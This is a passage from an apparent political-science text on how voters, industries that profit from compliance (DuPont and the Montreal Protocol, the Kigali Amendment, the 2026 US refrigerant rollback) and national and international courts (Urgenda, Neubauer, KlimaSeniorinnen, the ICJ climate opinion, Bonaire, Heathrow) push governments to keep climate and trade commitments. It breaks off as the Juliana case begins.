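Suppose that learning of a breach lowers approval of a policy by 10 points, but only a fifth of voters learn of it. Approval in the whole electorate then falls by 2 points. If one in ten of those who changed their minds also changes their vote, the government loses 0.2 percent of the vote. That could decide a very close election, but most governments would accept the loss if the breach pleased a well-organised industry.

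Most of the surveys asked about the policy, not the politician responsible for it. Tingley and Tomz accept that the effects might have been smaller if they had asked about politicians, whom voters judge on many other things. An experiment in Pakistan came closer to measuring votes. Its 614 respondents considered proposals on women's rights, and support was 11 points higher among those who heard that the proposals came from the United Nations. Their willingness to act, which included voting for a party that made women's rights a main goal, was 8 points higher, but they could tell an interviewer this without having to act on it.

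Evidence from real elections is much harder to interpret. In Kenya, the International Criminal Court's charges seem to have cost Uhuru Kenyatta votes where his support had been moderate, but he still won. In Canada, Stephen Harper's government took office in 2006 and abandoned the country's Kyoto Protocol commitment to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. It won the elections of 2008 and 2011, then announced in December 2011 that Canada would leave the treaty. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, lost the 2020 election, and won in 2024 after promising to leave again. Leaving a treaty under its own rules isn't a breach, and voters in all these elections decided mainly on other issues. Still, any punishment for abandoning the commitments was too small to prevent Harper's two wins or Trump's in 2024.

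Such cases probably understate how much voters constrain governments. A leader who expects voters to punish a breach has good reason to avoid it, so the breaches that occur will tend to be ones leaders thought they could survive. When a government keeps a commitment because it fears voters, there is no lost election for researchers to study.

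## Industries that gain from compliance

A company that has rebuilt its factory to meet a rule on refrigerants can lose millions if the government weakens the rule, while most voters lose very little. Such a company can be a stronger enforcer than an NGO, which may care just as much but usually has less money and information.

Suppose keeping a commitment is worth $60 million a year. If 60 million people share the gain, each gets a dollar, and few will even write a letter to support it. Three manufacturers sharing it would get $20 million each and could justify spending a good part of that on lawyers and lobbyists. The manufacturers also know things outsiders have to guess, such as what a substitute costs and whether a competitor is still selling a banned product. In an American court they can often establish standing by showing that they lost money, whereas an environmental group usually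 has to show that the breach harms particular members.

### Four ways to gain

| Source of gain | Why the firm wants the commitment kept | When its interest may fade |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the compliant product | Customers buy it only if the old product is restricted | Someone else sells a cheaper alternative |
| Burdening a rival | The rule raises the rival's costs more than its own | The rival catches up |
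| Keeping access to a foreign market | Other countries restrict trade with states that stay out or break the rules | The foreign market shrinks or stops checking |
| Protecting an investment | It has already paid to comply and its competitors have not | The new equipment has paid for itself |

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a struggle over whose assets will keep their value. It sets owners of assets that add to warming, such as fossil fuel plants, against owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal houses. The value of a factory built to meet a climate rule also depends on policy, so a government that keeps to a deadline for several years may create defenders of the rule who did not exist when it made the promise.

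### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

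DuPont at first opposed regulation of CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, while warning that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. Consumer goods companies began to drop CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and American regulators then phased out most of their use in aerosols. European governments did not go as far, so European producers kept that market. The phase-out left American producers with spare capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise in real terms.

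DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005). DuPont found several, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal. The company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration showed little interest in further regulation.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In September 1986 the company announced its support for an international limit on emissions. It said that it had lacked sufficient market or regulatory incentives to commercialise CFC substitutes, and that with the right incentives they could be available in about five years.

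Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year later and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. The protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside it. A producer in such a country stood to lose its foreign customers, so it had reason to want its government to join. Members can also suspend the trading rights of a country that joins and then breaks the rules.

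In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1991 its executives encouraged the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to move faster, and President George H. W. Bush then brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. By then DuPont was a compliance constituency, pressing its own government to do more than the treaty required.

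### Did profit lead or follow?

DuPont said it had followed the science. One executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial consequences in the week of the 1988 decision. Sceptics point out that the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and that only a few large firms could make them. Some also suspect that expiring CFC patents influenced the company, though its officials denied this to Maxwell and Briscoe.

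Neither science nor profit alone explains DuPont's decision. Falkner notes that the 1988 findings did not require any particular policy, and most industries that used CFCs went on defending the existing limits. As for profit, European producers had much the same long-term interest in selling substitutes, yet France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont itself had shelved its substitutes a few years earlier, when it saw no regulation coming.

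DuPont probably supported a treaty, and later its tightening, because the threat of strict American rules had made the substitutes potentially profitable. Greenpeace's critical history, *Du Pont*, quotes the company's 1987 testimony that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation". The testimony may have been obstruction, but opposing unilateral regulation also made sense for a company that had lost ground to European producers the last time the United States acted alone.

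DuPont still didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or DuPont's substitutes, or redesigned the process so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the CFC they used fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

DuPont also resisted limits on its own substitutes. It had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway in 1990. The British chemical company ICI had moved more decisively into hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer. It was ready to give up HCFCs and wanted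 strict rules for them, as DuPont did for CFCs. European governments began to argue for tougher limits on HCFCs.

### When firms support costly climate rules

The political scientist Amanda Kennard uses a model in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) to explain why a firm would lobby for a rule that raises its own costs. In the model, two firms that sell the same product first offer campaign contributions to a policymaker, who chooses how strict the regulation will be, and then compete for customers. A firm's "green capital" is anything that makes the rule less costly for it, such as newer machinery or access to hydroelectric power.

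A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit, where *F* is the firm's green capital. Firm 1's profit is then

(α + *r*γ)² ÷ 9, where γ = 1/*F*₂ − 2/*F*₁

and α measures the size of the market. The first part of γ is the advantage firm 1 gets from its rival's higher costs, and the second is the harm from its own. Profit rises with regulation only if γ is positive, which requires firm 1 to have more than twice its rival's green capital.

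The next table shows this calculation for a market size of 10, a strictness of 3 and a rival with green capital of 1. Without regulation, each firm earns 11.1.

| Firm 1's green capital | Firm 1's profit under the rule | Rival's profit under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 2.8 |

A firm therefore needs to be more than somewhat cleaner than its rival to gain from the rule. In the first row, firm 1 loses much less money than its rival, but it still loses money and so opposes the rule. Foreign competition makes it harder to gain because importers do not bear the cost. If one foreign firm also sells in this market, firm 1 needs more than three times its domestic rival's green capital to gain.

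The Colorado electricity company Xcel opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004, then found that the standard was much harder on competitors with older gas plants. In 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter standard.

Kennard tested the argument on a 2009 bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions, which passed the House of Representatives but stalled in the Senate. A firm counted as a supporter if it had both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Firms were more likely to support it if more of their competitors were in places that relied on coal power or had coal reserves. A one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with about a 70 percent increase in the chance of support, while a firm's own reliance on coal power made no clear difference.

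That supports the idea that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But fewer than one firm in a hundred lobbied for the bill, so a 70 percent rise lifts the chance of lobbying only from about 0.8 to 1.4 percent. Kennard also cautions that the results are correlations. And because the bill was a domestic proposal, the study shows which firms might defend a climate commitment, but it doesn't show that a treaty gave them extra influence.

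### How retaliation recruits exporters

An orange grower has no particular reason to care whether the government keeps its promises about steel tariffs. But if a foreign government threatens to retaliate with a tariff on oranges, the grower can avoid the loss only by persuading their own government to drop the steel tariff, and so becomes part of the compliance constituency.

Foreign governments aim retaliatory tariffs at exporters who can press their own government to comply. After the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely fought state in presidential elections. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the steel tariffs in November 2003, and President George W. Bush lifted them the next month. American manufacturers that bought steel had also campaigned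 against the tariffs, so pressure from exporters doesn't fully explain his decision. This way of enforcing WTO rules has become less reliable because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can therefore stall the ruling by appealing.

*Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* (Goldstein and Martin 2000) warns that more legalization may not always produce more cooperation. As trade rules have become more legalized, domestic groups have gained better information about how agreements will affect them, and this changes who mobilises. More precise rules ought to help exporters, who can see exactly what they stand to lose, but industries that expect an agreement to hurt them may organise against it before the government signs.

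Suppose a government plans to cut tariffs in 10 of 100 industries, and each cut will cost the affected industry $50 million. Fighting the plan costs an industry $10 million. If nobody knows which industries will be on the list, each has a 10% chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $5 million, so none of them fights. Once the government publishes the list, the ten industries on it each expect to lose $50 million and all ten fight, even though the total expected loss is $500 million in both cases.

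Exporters can read the list too, so precision doesn't always favour the opponents. It helps whichever side previously knew less, as in Dai's model. Goldstein and Martin accept that legalization can improve compliance with existing agreements, but worry that it may make further liberalisation harder.

### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to add them to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. The amendment commits countries to cutting HFCs by more than 80 percent over 30 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*.

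American companies wanted to sell the replacements they had already developed for hydrofluorocarbons, which the Kigali Amendment phases down. Inside Climate News' *Senate Votes to Ratify the Kigali Amendment* cites a 2018 industry study which estimated that the amendment would create 33,000 manufacturing jobs and raise exports by $5 billion by 2027. The industry wanted ratification, so it had a reason to estimate high. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also told senators that it might count their votes in its annual scorecard.

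Supporters also warned that American companies would face restrictions in foreign markets if the United States stayed out of the Kigali Amendment, according to Progressive Hub's *Senate approves international climate treaty with bipartisan support*. Members of the amendment must stop trading HFCs with non-members from 2033. Republicans had urged Donald Trump to submit the amendment to the Senate, but he never did. The Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27 (Washington Examiner, *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants*, 2022).

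Ratifying the Kigali Amendment changed little in American law, because Congress had already passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in 2020. The Act required the EPA to phase down HFCs by 85 percent over fifteen years. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* says that the Act essentially imposed the amendment's obligations in advance. According to a 2022 statement in the Congressional Record, the amendment gives the EPA no new authority and has no direct force in domestic law. A company or an NGO would therefore base a legal claim on the AIM Act rather than the treaty.

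World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). These targets are a modest test so far, because the first step for most developing countries is only a freeze.

### The refrigerant rollback of 2026

In May 2026 the EPA relaxed a 2023 rule that had set deadlines for new equipment to use refrigerants that cause less warming. EPA officials said the changes would relieve businesses of a burden (Gray 2026, *EPA Final Rule's Impact on R-410A Deadlines*). But many of those businesses objected, and *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick 2026) describes a backlash among American manufacturers over the delay for grocery refrigerators.

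By June, cooling industry trade groups had challenged the EPA's refrigerant rule in court. *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court* (Slone, 2026) quotes HARDI, which represents distributors, calling the departure from the original deadlines "legally flawed, economically reckless". *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback* (Gray, 2026) reports that state attorneys general and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also sued. In August, industry groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to speed up their case, arguing that the delay harms manufacturers who have invested in compliance (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*).

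Kennard's model predicts that firms will spend very little on lobbying for regulation when the policymaker sees no value in it. The AIM Act gave the refrigerant companies another option by letting them take the dispute to court. The Act survived a separate challenge in June, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against the EPA's implementation of it (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

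The industry is divided, though. McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, reports that Alta Refrigeration is suing because the rollback did not go far enough. The industry's opposition also failed to stop the EPA from issuing the new rule. The rule does not necessarily breach the Kigali Amendment, which limits a country's total HFC production and consumption but does not set deadlines for particular kinds of refrigerator. The companies are defending the domestic law that implements the commitment, and they may not need any other part of it.

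An industry's support for compliance can disappear quickly. In 2021 General Motors announced that it aimed to sell only zero-emission cars by 2035. California later set the same deadline for ending sales of most new petrol cars. In 2025, with electric cars selling more slowly than the company had hoped, General Motors lobbied Congress to block California's rule, and Congress did so. The company had invested billions of dollars in electric cars, but it still earned most of its money from petrol ones.

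Firms may also support an international agreement because it keeps domestic rules lax. *Market responses to global governance* argues that polluting companies can profit from climate agreements of this kind. Its main example is the European firms that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008. Such firms have good reason to defend the agreement until their governments start charging for the permits.

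## National courts and non-binding climate targets

The refrigerant companies could sue the EPA because Congress had written limits on HFCs into a statute. Campaigners who want to enforce a climate target often have no such statute. The targets in NDCs are not binding, and the figures that governments endorse at climate conferences usually have even less legal force. Yet judges in several countries have ordered governments to cut emissions or tighten their climate laws, and have used these figures to decide how much the governments must do.

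A court can use a non-binding climate target to help interpret a binding rule that is too vague to apply without one. Courts use professional guidelines in a similar way. Suppose a surgeon ignores a guideline on infection and the patient dies. The guideline isn't law, so nobody can sue the surgeon simply for ignoring it. But the surgeon has a legal duty to take reasonable care, and a judge will consider the guideline when deciding what a careful surgeon would have done.

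### Four routes from a target to a duty

| How the judge uses the target | Binding rule behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence of what a duty of care requires | Negligence law | Urgenda, Netherlands, first judgment (2015) |
| As a guide to reading a constitution or human rights treaty | The right to life, or a duty to future generations | Neubauer, Germany (2021) |
| As the content of a domestic statute | The statute itself | Grande-Synthe, France (2021) |
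| As a standard the state has itself accepted | Usually one of the rules above | Bonaire, Netherlands (2026) |

A statute is the most secure legal basis, but parliament can repeal it. Constitutions and human rights treaties are harder to change, but they rarely mention emissions, so judges must interpret more and are more easily accused of making policy. A state's earlier acceptance of a standard seldom creates a duty by itself. It mainly weakens the government's defence, because the government will struggle to convince a judge that a figure its minister endorsed at a UN conference is arbitrary.

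Avila, Campos and colleagues, campaign lawyers writing for other litigators, distinguish two kinds of climate case. In an "ambition gap" case, claimants argue that a target is too weak, while in an "implementation gap" case they accept the target but argue that the government is failing to carry it out. Judges usually find the second argument easier to uphold because parliament or the government has already chosen the target.

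### Urgenda v. Netherlands

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, sued the government in 2013 on behalf of itself and 886 citizens. It asked the court to order the government to cut emissions to 25 to 40 percent below their 1990 level by 2020.

The range came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. According to the report, developed countries as a group would need to cut emissions by that much to help keep greenhouse gases at about 450 parts per million, a level that offered a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. No treaty required the cut, but governments, including the Dutch one, had referred to the range at several UN conferences. The Netherlands had also aimed for a 30 percent cut until about 2011, when it switched to its share of the European Union's 20 percent target. By the time of the first judgment,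 it was on course for a cut of 14 to 17 percent.

In June 2015, the district court ordered an emissions cut of at least 25 percent, the bottom of the IPCC range. The judges held that Urgenda, as an organisation, could not claim to be a victim under the European Convention on Human Rights, and that the UN climate treaties created obligations only between states. They relied instead on the duty of care in Dutch negligence law, and used the treaties and the IPCC range to decide what that duty required. They weighed how serious the danger was against the burden of preventing it, and noted that the government had not argued that a 25 percent cut would be unaffordable.

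In October 2018, the court of appeal upheld the order on a different basis. It relied directly on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private life, family life and the home. The judges reasoned that the convention's rule about victims governs who can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. It does not stop a Dutch association from relying on the convention in a Dutch court, where the law lets associations sue to protect other people's interests.

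**The Supreme Court, December 2019.** The Supreme Court upheld the order. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. Articles 2 and 8 oblige a state to protect people from a real and serious risk, even one that threatens a whole population and will fully materialise only decades later.
2. Each state must do its part. The Netherlands produced only about 0.5 percent of the world's emissions, but if that were an excuse, most countries could use it.
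3. To decide how large that part is, judges can look for common ground in science and in statements that governments have widely accepted, including non-binding ones. This pointed to at least 25 percent.
4. A government that wants to do less by 2020 and catch up later has to explain why that would still be safe, and the Dutch government had not.

The third step is the most open to attack. The government pointed out that the IPCC range described developed countries as a group, and some could do less if others did more. The judges answered that Dutch emissions per person were high and that the government had given no good reason why the Netherlands should do less than the group's minimum. That answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on which side has to justify the target.

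The government also objected that the order breached the separation of powers by forcing parliament to legislate on a political question. The Supreme Court agreed that judges may not order parliament to pass a law with particular contents. But this order set only a result and let the government and parliament choose how to achieve it, for example by closing power stations or taxing fuel. The court added that judges are responsible for deciding whether politicians have stayed within the law.

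The answer works well for the choice of measures but less well for the choice of number, because moving from 20 to 25 percent was arguably the biggest political decision in the case. The judges limited this problem by choosing the lowest figure they thought defensible.

### What the Dutch government did next

The Urgenda order carried no fine, and the government was slow to act while it appealed. It closed one coal-fired power station, Hemweg, at the end of 2019, about five years earlier than planned. In April 2020 it announced a larger package, with subsidies for saving energy and limits on the remaining coal plants. Parliament later capped those plants at 35 percent of their capacity, but the cap took effect only in 2022. The government lifted it that June, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce.

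Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5 percent below their 1990 level, so the country narrowly complied with the ruling. It is less clear how much of the cut the ruling caused. In late 2019 the government's environmental assessment agency had forecast a cut of about 23 percent for 2020, but the winter of 2020 was mild and the pandemic kept people at home. Emissions rose again in 2021. The early closure of Hemweg was a real change, but it also released permits in the EU's carbon market that other companies could have used. The market's rules cancel some of that surplus.

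Urgenda may have had more influence as a model for other lawsuits than through its effect on the Dutch power sector. Lawyers in other countries copied its arguments, although their courts often reasoned differently.

### Neubauer and the costs left for later

Germany's 2019 climate law required a 55 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but included almost nothing about later years. Luisa Neubauer and other young people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this was too little.

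In a decision published in April 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected to the climate law's lack of sufficient provisions for cutting emissions after 2030, but did not find the 55 percent target for 2030 unconstitutional. The constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, and the judges read that duty in light of the Paris temperature goal, which parliament had written into the climate law.

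The judges then used a carbon budget, the total a country can still emit while keeping to a temperature limit. The government's environmental advisers had estimated Germany's budget at 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The existing target would leave less than 1 billion tonnes after 2030, enough for about two years at the rate the law then allowed. People who were young in 2021 would therefore face drastic restrictions on how they travelled, heated their homes and worked. The judges treated this as a threat to young people's freedom that had already begun.

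This reasoning avoids some of the difficulty in Urgenda. The judges did not tell parliament how deeply to cut emissions by 2030, but they required it to plan for the years after 2030 and not to leave nearly all of the burden until then.

Parliament responded within three months, with a federal election due in September. It raised the 2030 target to 65 percent, set a target of 88 percent for 2040, and moved the climate neutrality date from 2050 to 2045. The court had not asked for a higher 2030 target, so the ruling probably strengthened politicians who already wanted one.

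The government later loosened the law. The old version set an annual limit for each sector, such as transport or buildings, and required the responsible ministry to produce an emergency programme if its sector exceeded the limit. Environmental groups sued over missing programmes, and a Berlin court ruled for them in November 2023. In 2024 parliament replaced the enforceable annual limits with a test of projected emissions across all sectors, and the government now has to act only if the projections show an overshoot two years in a row. The headline targets remained, but campaigners lost a precise rule that they had already used successfully in court.

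German emissions rose in 2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, then fell by about 10 percent in 2023. By 2024 they were about 48 percent below 1990 levels. Weak industrial output and a drop in coal-fired electricity explain much of the 2023 fall, so the fall is hard to attribute to the courts.

### South Korea fills the same gap

In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court reached a similar conclusion about a law that set a target for 2030 and promised carbon neutrality by 2050, but gave no figures for 2031 to 2049. The judges held unanimously that the law therefore failed to protect future generations, and gave parliament until the end of February 2026 to amend it. The claimants included children, one of whom was an embryo when the case began.

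The challenge to the 2030 target, a 40 percent cut from 2018 levels, failed. Five of the nine judges thought the government had calculated part of its plan misleadingly, but the court needs six votes to strike down a measure. The case mainly adds evidence that courts can adopt the German reasoning in a country with a different constitution and no regional human rights court.

In November 2025 the South Korean government adopted a target of cutting emissions by 53 to 61 percent by 2035, which covers only the first part of the gap. The country's emissions fell by about 2 percent in 2024, but the ruling came too late in the year to have contributed much.

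### Grande-Synthe and the power to look ahead

Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town on France's northern coast, asked the government to take stronger climate measures. It received no reply and took the matter to the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. The judges granted the town standing because of its exposure to flooding, but refused it to the mayor, who had argued that his own house was at risk.

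The judges also held that the Paris Agreement had no direct effect in French law, so the town could not rely on the agreement alone. But French law already required a 40 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, and the judges said they would read that law in light of the agreement.

The Conseil d'État examined whether France was on a path to meet its 2030 target, although the government could have argued that the target could not yet be missed. In July 2021 the court found that existing measures would not be enough and ordered the government to take more by March 2022. This review before the deadline was probably the most useful part of the case for other campaigners, because a ruling after 2030 would have come too late to affect emissions.

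France passed a climate law that summer and reported many other measures. In May 2023 the judges decided that the government still had not shown it would meet the target, and they set another deadline of June 2024 without imposing a fine. They noted that the pandemic and the energy crisis accounted for part of the recent reductions. French emissions fell by about 6 percent in 2023, when nuclear and hydroelectric output also recovered from a poor year.

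### KlimaSeniorinnen at Strasbourg

The KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, argued that heatwaves put them at particular risk. Swiss courts would not hear their claim, so they took it to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. This was a judicial version of the boomerang pattern, in which groups blocked at home seek outside pressure on their own government.

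In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had breached Article 8. The country had missed its own 2020 target and had not set a carbon budget or any equivalent limit on its future emissions. The court set a very high threshold for individual standing, which the four women who had applied in their own names did not meet, but it gave standing to the association. This allows organised groups to bring climate cases without requiring the court to hear every European concerned about the climate.

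The judgment also held that states have little freedom to decide whether to act or to set targets weaker than the climate goal requires, but wide freedom to choose their measures. Judges in the 46 countries that belong to the convention can now start from this test.

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament passed declarations accusing the court of judicial activism and saying that Switzerland had no reason to do more. In August the government said that the country already met the judgment's requirements and criticised the court for extending the convention. Foreign judges were an easier target than Swiss ones would have been, which fits research on how outside criticism can backfire. The committee of European governments that supervises such judgments did not consider the matter closed and asked Switzerland for more information about its carbon budget.

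In 2023, the year before the ruling, Swiss emissions were about 26 percent below their 1990 level. Voters approved a law that year requiring net zero by 2050, so a continued decline would be weak evidence that the ruling had an effect.

### What the International Court of Justice said about climate plans

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, issued an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Students from the Pacific islands had started the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to request it. The opinion is not binding, but it was unanimous and dealt directly with nationally determined contributions (NDCs).

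The court disagreed with the many governments that had treated the content of an NDC as theirs alone to decide. According to the passages that Avila and colleagues collect, each plan must be more demanding than the last, reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", and be capable of making an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard for each country depends partly on its past emissions and level of development.

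The court also said that once a government has filed a plan, it must make its best efforts to meet the target, with measures reasonably capable of achieving it, but does not have to guarantee that it will succeed. Suppose two countries each promise a 40 percent cut and achieve only 30 percent. One passed strong laws, but a long drought then shut down its hydroelectric dams, while the other never passed any laws. Under the opinion, only the second has clearly broken its obligation.

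Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, welcomes much of this but finds some of the reasoning weak. The drafters of the Paris Agreement wrote that each successive plan "will" be more ambitious, and used "shall" elsewhere when they meant to create a duty. The judges treated the two words as almost equivalent. They also relied on later conference decisions to make 1.5°C the agreement's primary goal, although those decisions had reaffirmed the original range, from "well below 2°C" to 1.5°C. Rajamani thinks the judges could have used better arguments, such as advances in climate science.

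The opinion also didn't create a body to check the plans. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can take up a country's failure to file an NDC, but not the weakness of an NDC it has filed. Rajamani therefore concludes that oversight is still largely national, which leaves domestic courts to do much of the work of applying the opinion.

Diplomats have made little use of the ICJ's climate opinion. Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case*, reports that Saudi Arabia called any mention of the opinion a "red line" at the November 2025 climate conference, and that the conference's final decision did not mention it. In May 2026, however, the General Assembly called on states to comply with the obligations the court had identified.

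### The Bonaire judgment

The Dutch courts were among the first to use the opinion. Rising seas threaten the low-lying south of Bonaire, a Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that has been part of the Netherlands since 2010. Greenpeace sued the Dutch government on the islanders' behalf, and The Hague District Court (2026) ruled in January that the government had violated their rights.

The judges began with the Strasbourg test from KlimaSeniorinnen and used UN agreements to decide what it required. They quoted the ICJ's statement that a state cannot satisfy a duty to adopt climate policies by adopting them "as a mere formality". The policies must be able to achieve the goal. They also relied on figures from UN climate conferences and treated one of these, a 43 percent cut in emissions from 2019 levels by 2030, as the minimum for a developed country.

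The Dutch government had never extended the Paris Agreement to Bonaire, but the court said the UN agreements still reflected an international consensus about what states owe their citizens. This is a strong example of the second route in the table, since the judges used a treaty that did not apply to the island to interpret another treaty that did.

Dutch policy failed in several ways. The Climate Act's target of a 55 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 was not binding, since ministers only had to "strive" for it. The Hague District Court's summary of the case, *Dutch State insufficiently protects Bonaire inhabitants against climate change*, puts the chance of meeting even this target below 5 percent. The government had no concrete plans for 2030 to 2050 and had not made clear how much the country could still emit. The court also found discrimination, because the European Netherlands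 had had a coherent climate adaptation plan since 2016 and Bonaire still had none.

The weakest part of the ruling is its comparison of targets. The judges saw a "strong indication" that the Dutch target, a 55 percent cut from 1990 levels, was below the UN minimum, a 43 percent cut from 2019 levels, partly because the Dutch target left out much of the pollution from aviation and shipping. But Dutch emissions in 2019 were already about 18 percent below 1990, so a further 43 percent cut would leave about 47 percent of the 1990 level (0.82 × 0.57), a cut of 53 percent. Without aviation and shipping, the Dutch target was therefore slightly stricter. The 43 percent figure is also a global average that conference delegates never divided among countries. It is much harder to dispute the court's finding that the Dutch target was not binding and that the government would almost certainly miss it.

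The court ordered the government to:

- write binding targets for the whole economy into law within eighteen months, by 28 July 2027, with intermediate targets up to 2050
- disclose how much the Netherlands can still emit
- have an adaptation plan that covers Bonaire in operation by 2030

The court refused to order a national carbon budget or to set the targets itself, because the government could choose how to meet its obligations. The government had to start complying at once, even if it appealed, because the judges thought the order only required what it had already promised. They set no fine for missing a deadline, and the legal costs came to €3,741.

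*Dutch state appeals Bonaire climate change ruling* (Kroet and de Briant, 2026) reported the government's appeal in April. The cabinet cited significant legal reasons for appealing (Curaçao Chronicle, 2026). In July the public broadcaster NOS found that the government was not taking steps to meet its obligations (Quell, 2026, *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling*). A member of parliament then asked whether the State must obey court orders like everyone else and whether the cabinet recognised the urgency of this order. The climate minister answered yes to both questions in a written reply (Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026, *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen*).

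The government also asked the court of appeal to suspend the order, but on 24 November the judges largely refused (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*). They let the government leave international aviation and shipping out of the targets for now. According to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026), Greenpeace had never asked for an order on those emissions, so the lower court should not have made one. The Dutch government's letter to parliament of 4 December, *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026), covers this decision and the rest of the appeal, which is still pending. It is too early to look for any effect on emissions.

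### Heathrow: when a treaty is not government policy

Britain is one of the common law countries where a treaty needs an act of parliament to have domestic force. This rule stops ministers from changing the law just by signing a treaty.

In 2018 the transport secretary approved a policy supporting a third runway at Heathrow airport. Planning law required the secretary to explain how the document took account of "Government policy" on climate change. Campaigners argued that this included the Paris Agreement, which Britain had ratified and ministers had praised in parliament. The Court of Appeal agreed in February 2020 and ruled the runway policy unlawful.

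The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in December. It read "Government policy" narrowly, as a clear and formal written statement of an established position. Neither ratifying a treaty nor ministers' remarks about possible future targets met that definition. The judges feared that under a broader reading, any loose statement by a minister could become grounds for stopping a project. They also found that the transport secretary had taken the agreement into account, following the Climate Change Committee's advice that Britain's existing target was still compatible with it.

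After the ruling, claimants could no longer argue that accepting a standard abroad is enough to bind a state, but they could still bring claims based on a statute. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court held that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets fell short of the Climate Change Act. Ministers had to produce new plans, which they published in 2023 and 2025. British emissions in 2024 were about 54 percent below their 1990 level, but they had been falling for decades, mostly because of the decline of coal.

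Canada has a similar rule about treaties. In September 2025 its Federal Court struck out a claim by hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en people as too broad, but allowed them to rewrite it. According to Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026), the judge accepted that Canadian climate statutes had partly adopted the Paris temperature goal, and that courts may use the ICJ's opinion to interpret domestic law. So even in countries with this rule, a treaty may influence a case once the claimants find a statute or constitutional right to connect it to.

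### Juliana: when a court thinks it cannot help

In 2015, 21 young Americans sued the federal government in *Juliana v. United States*. They claimed a constitutional right to a climate capable of sustaining human life and asked the court to order the government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

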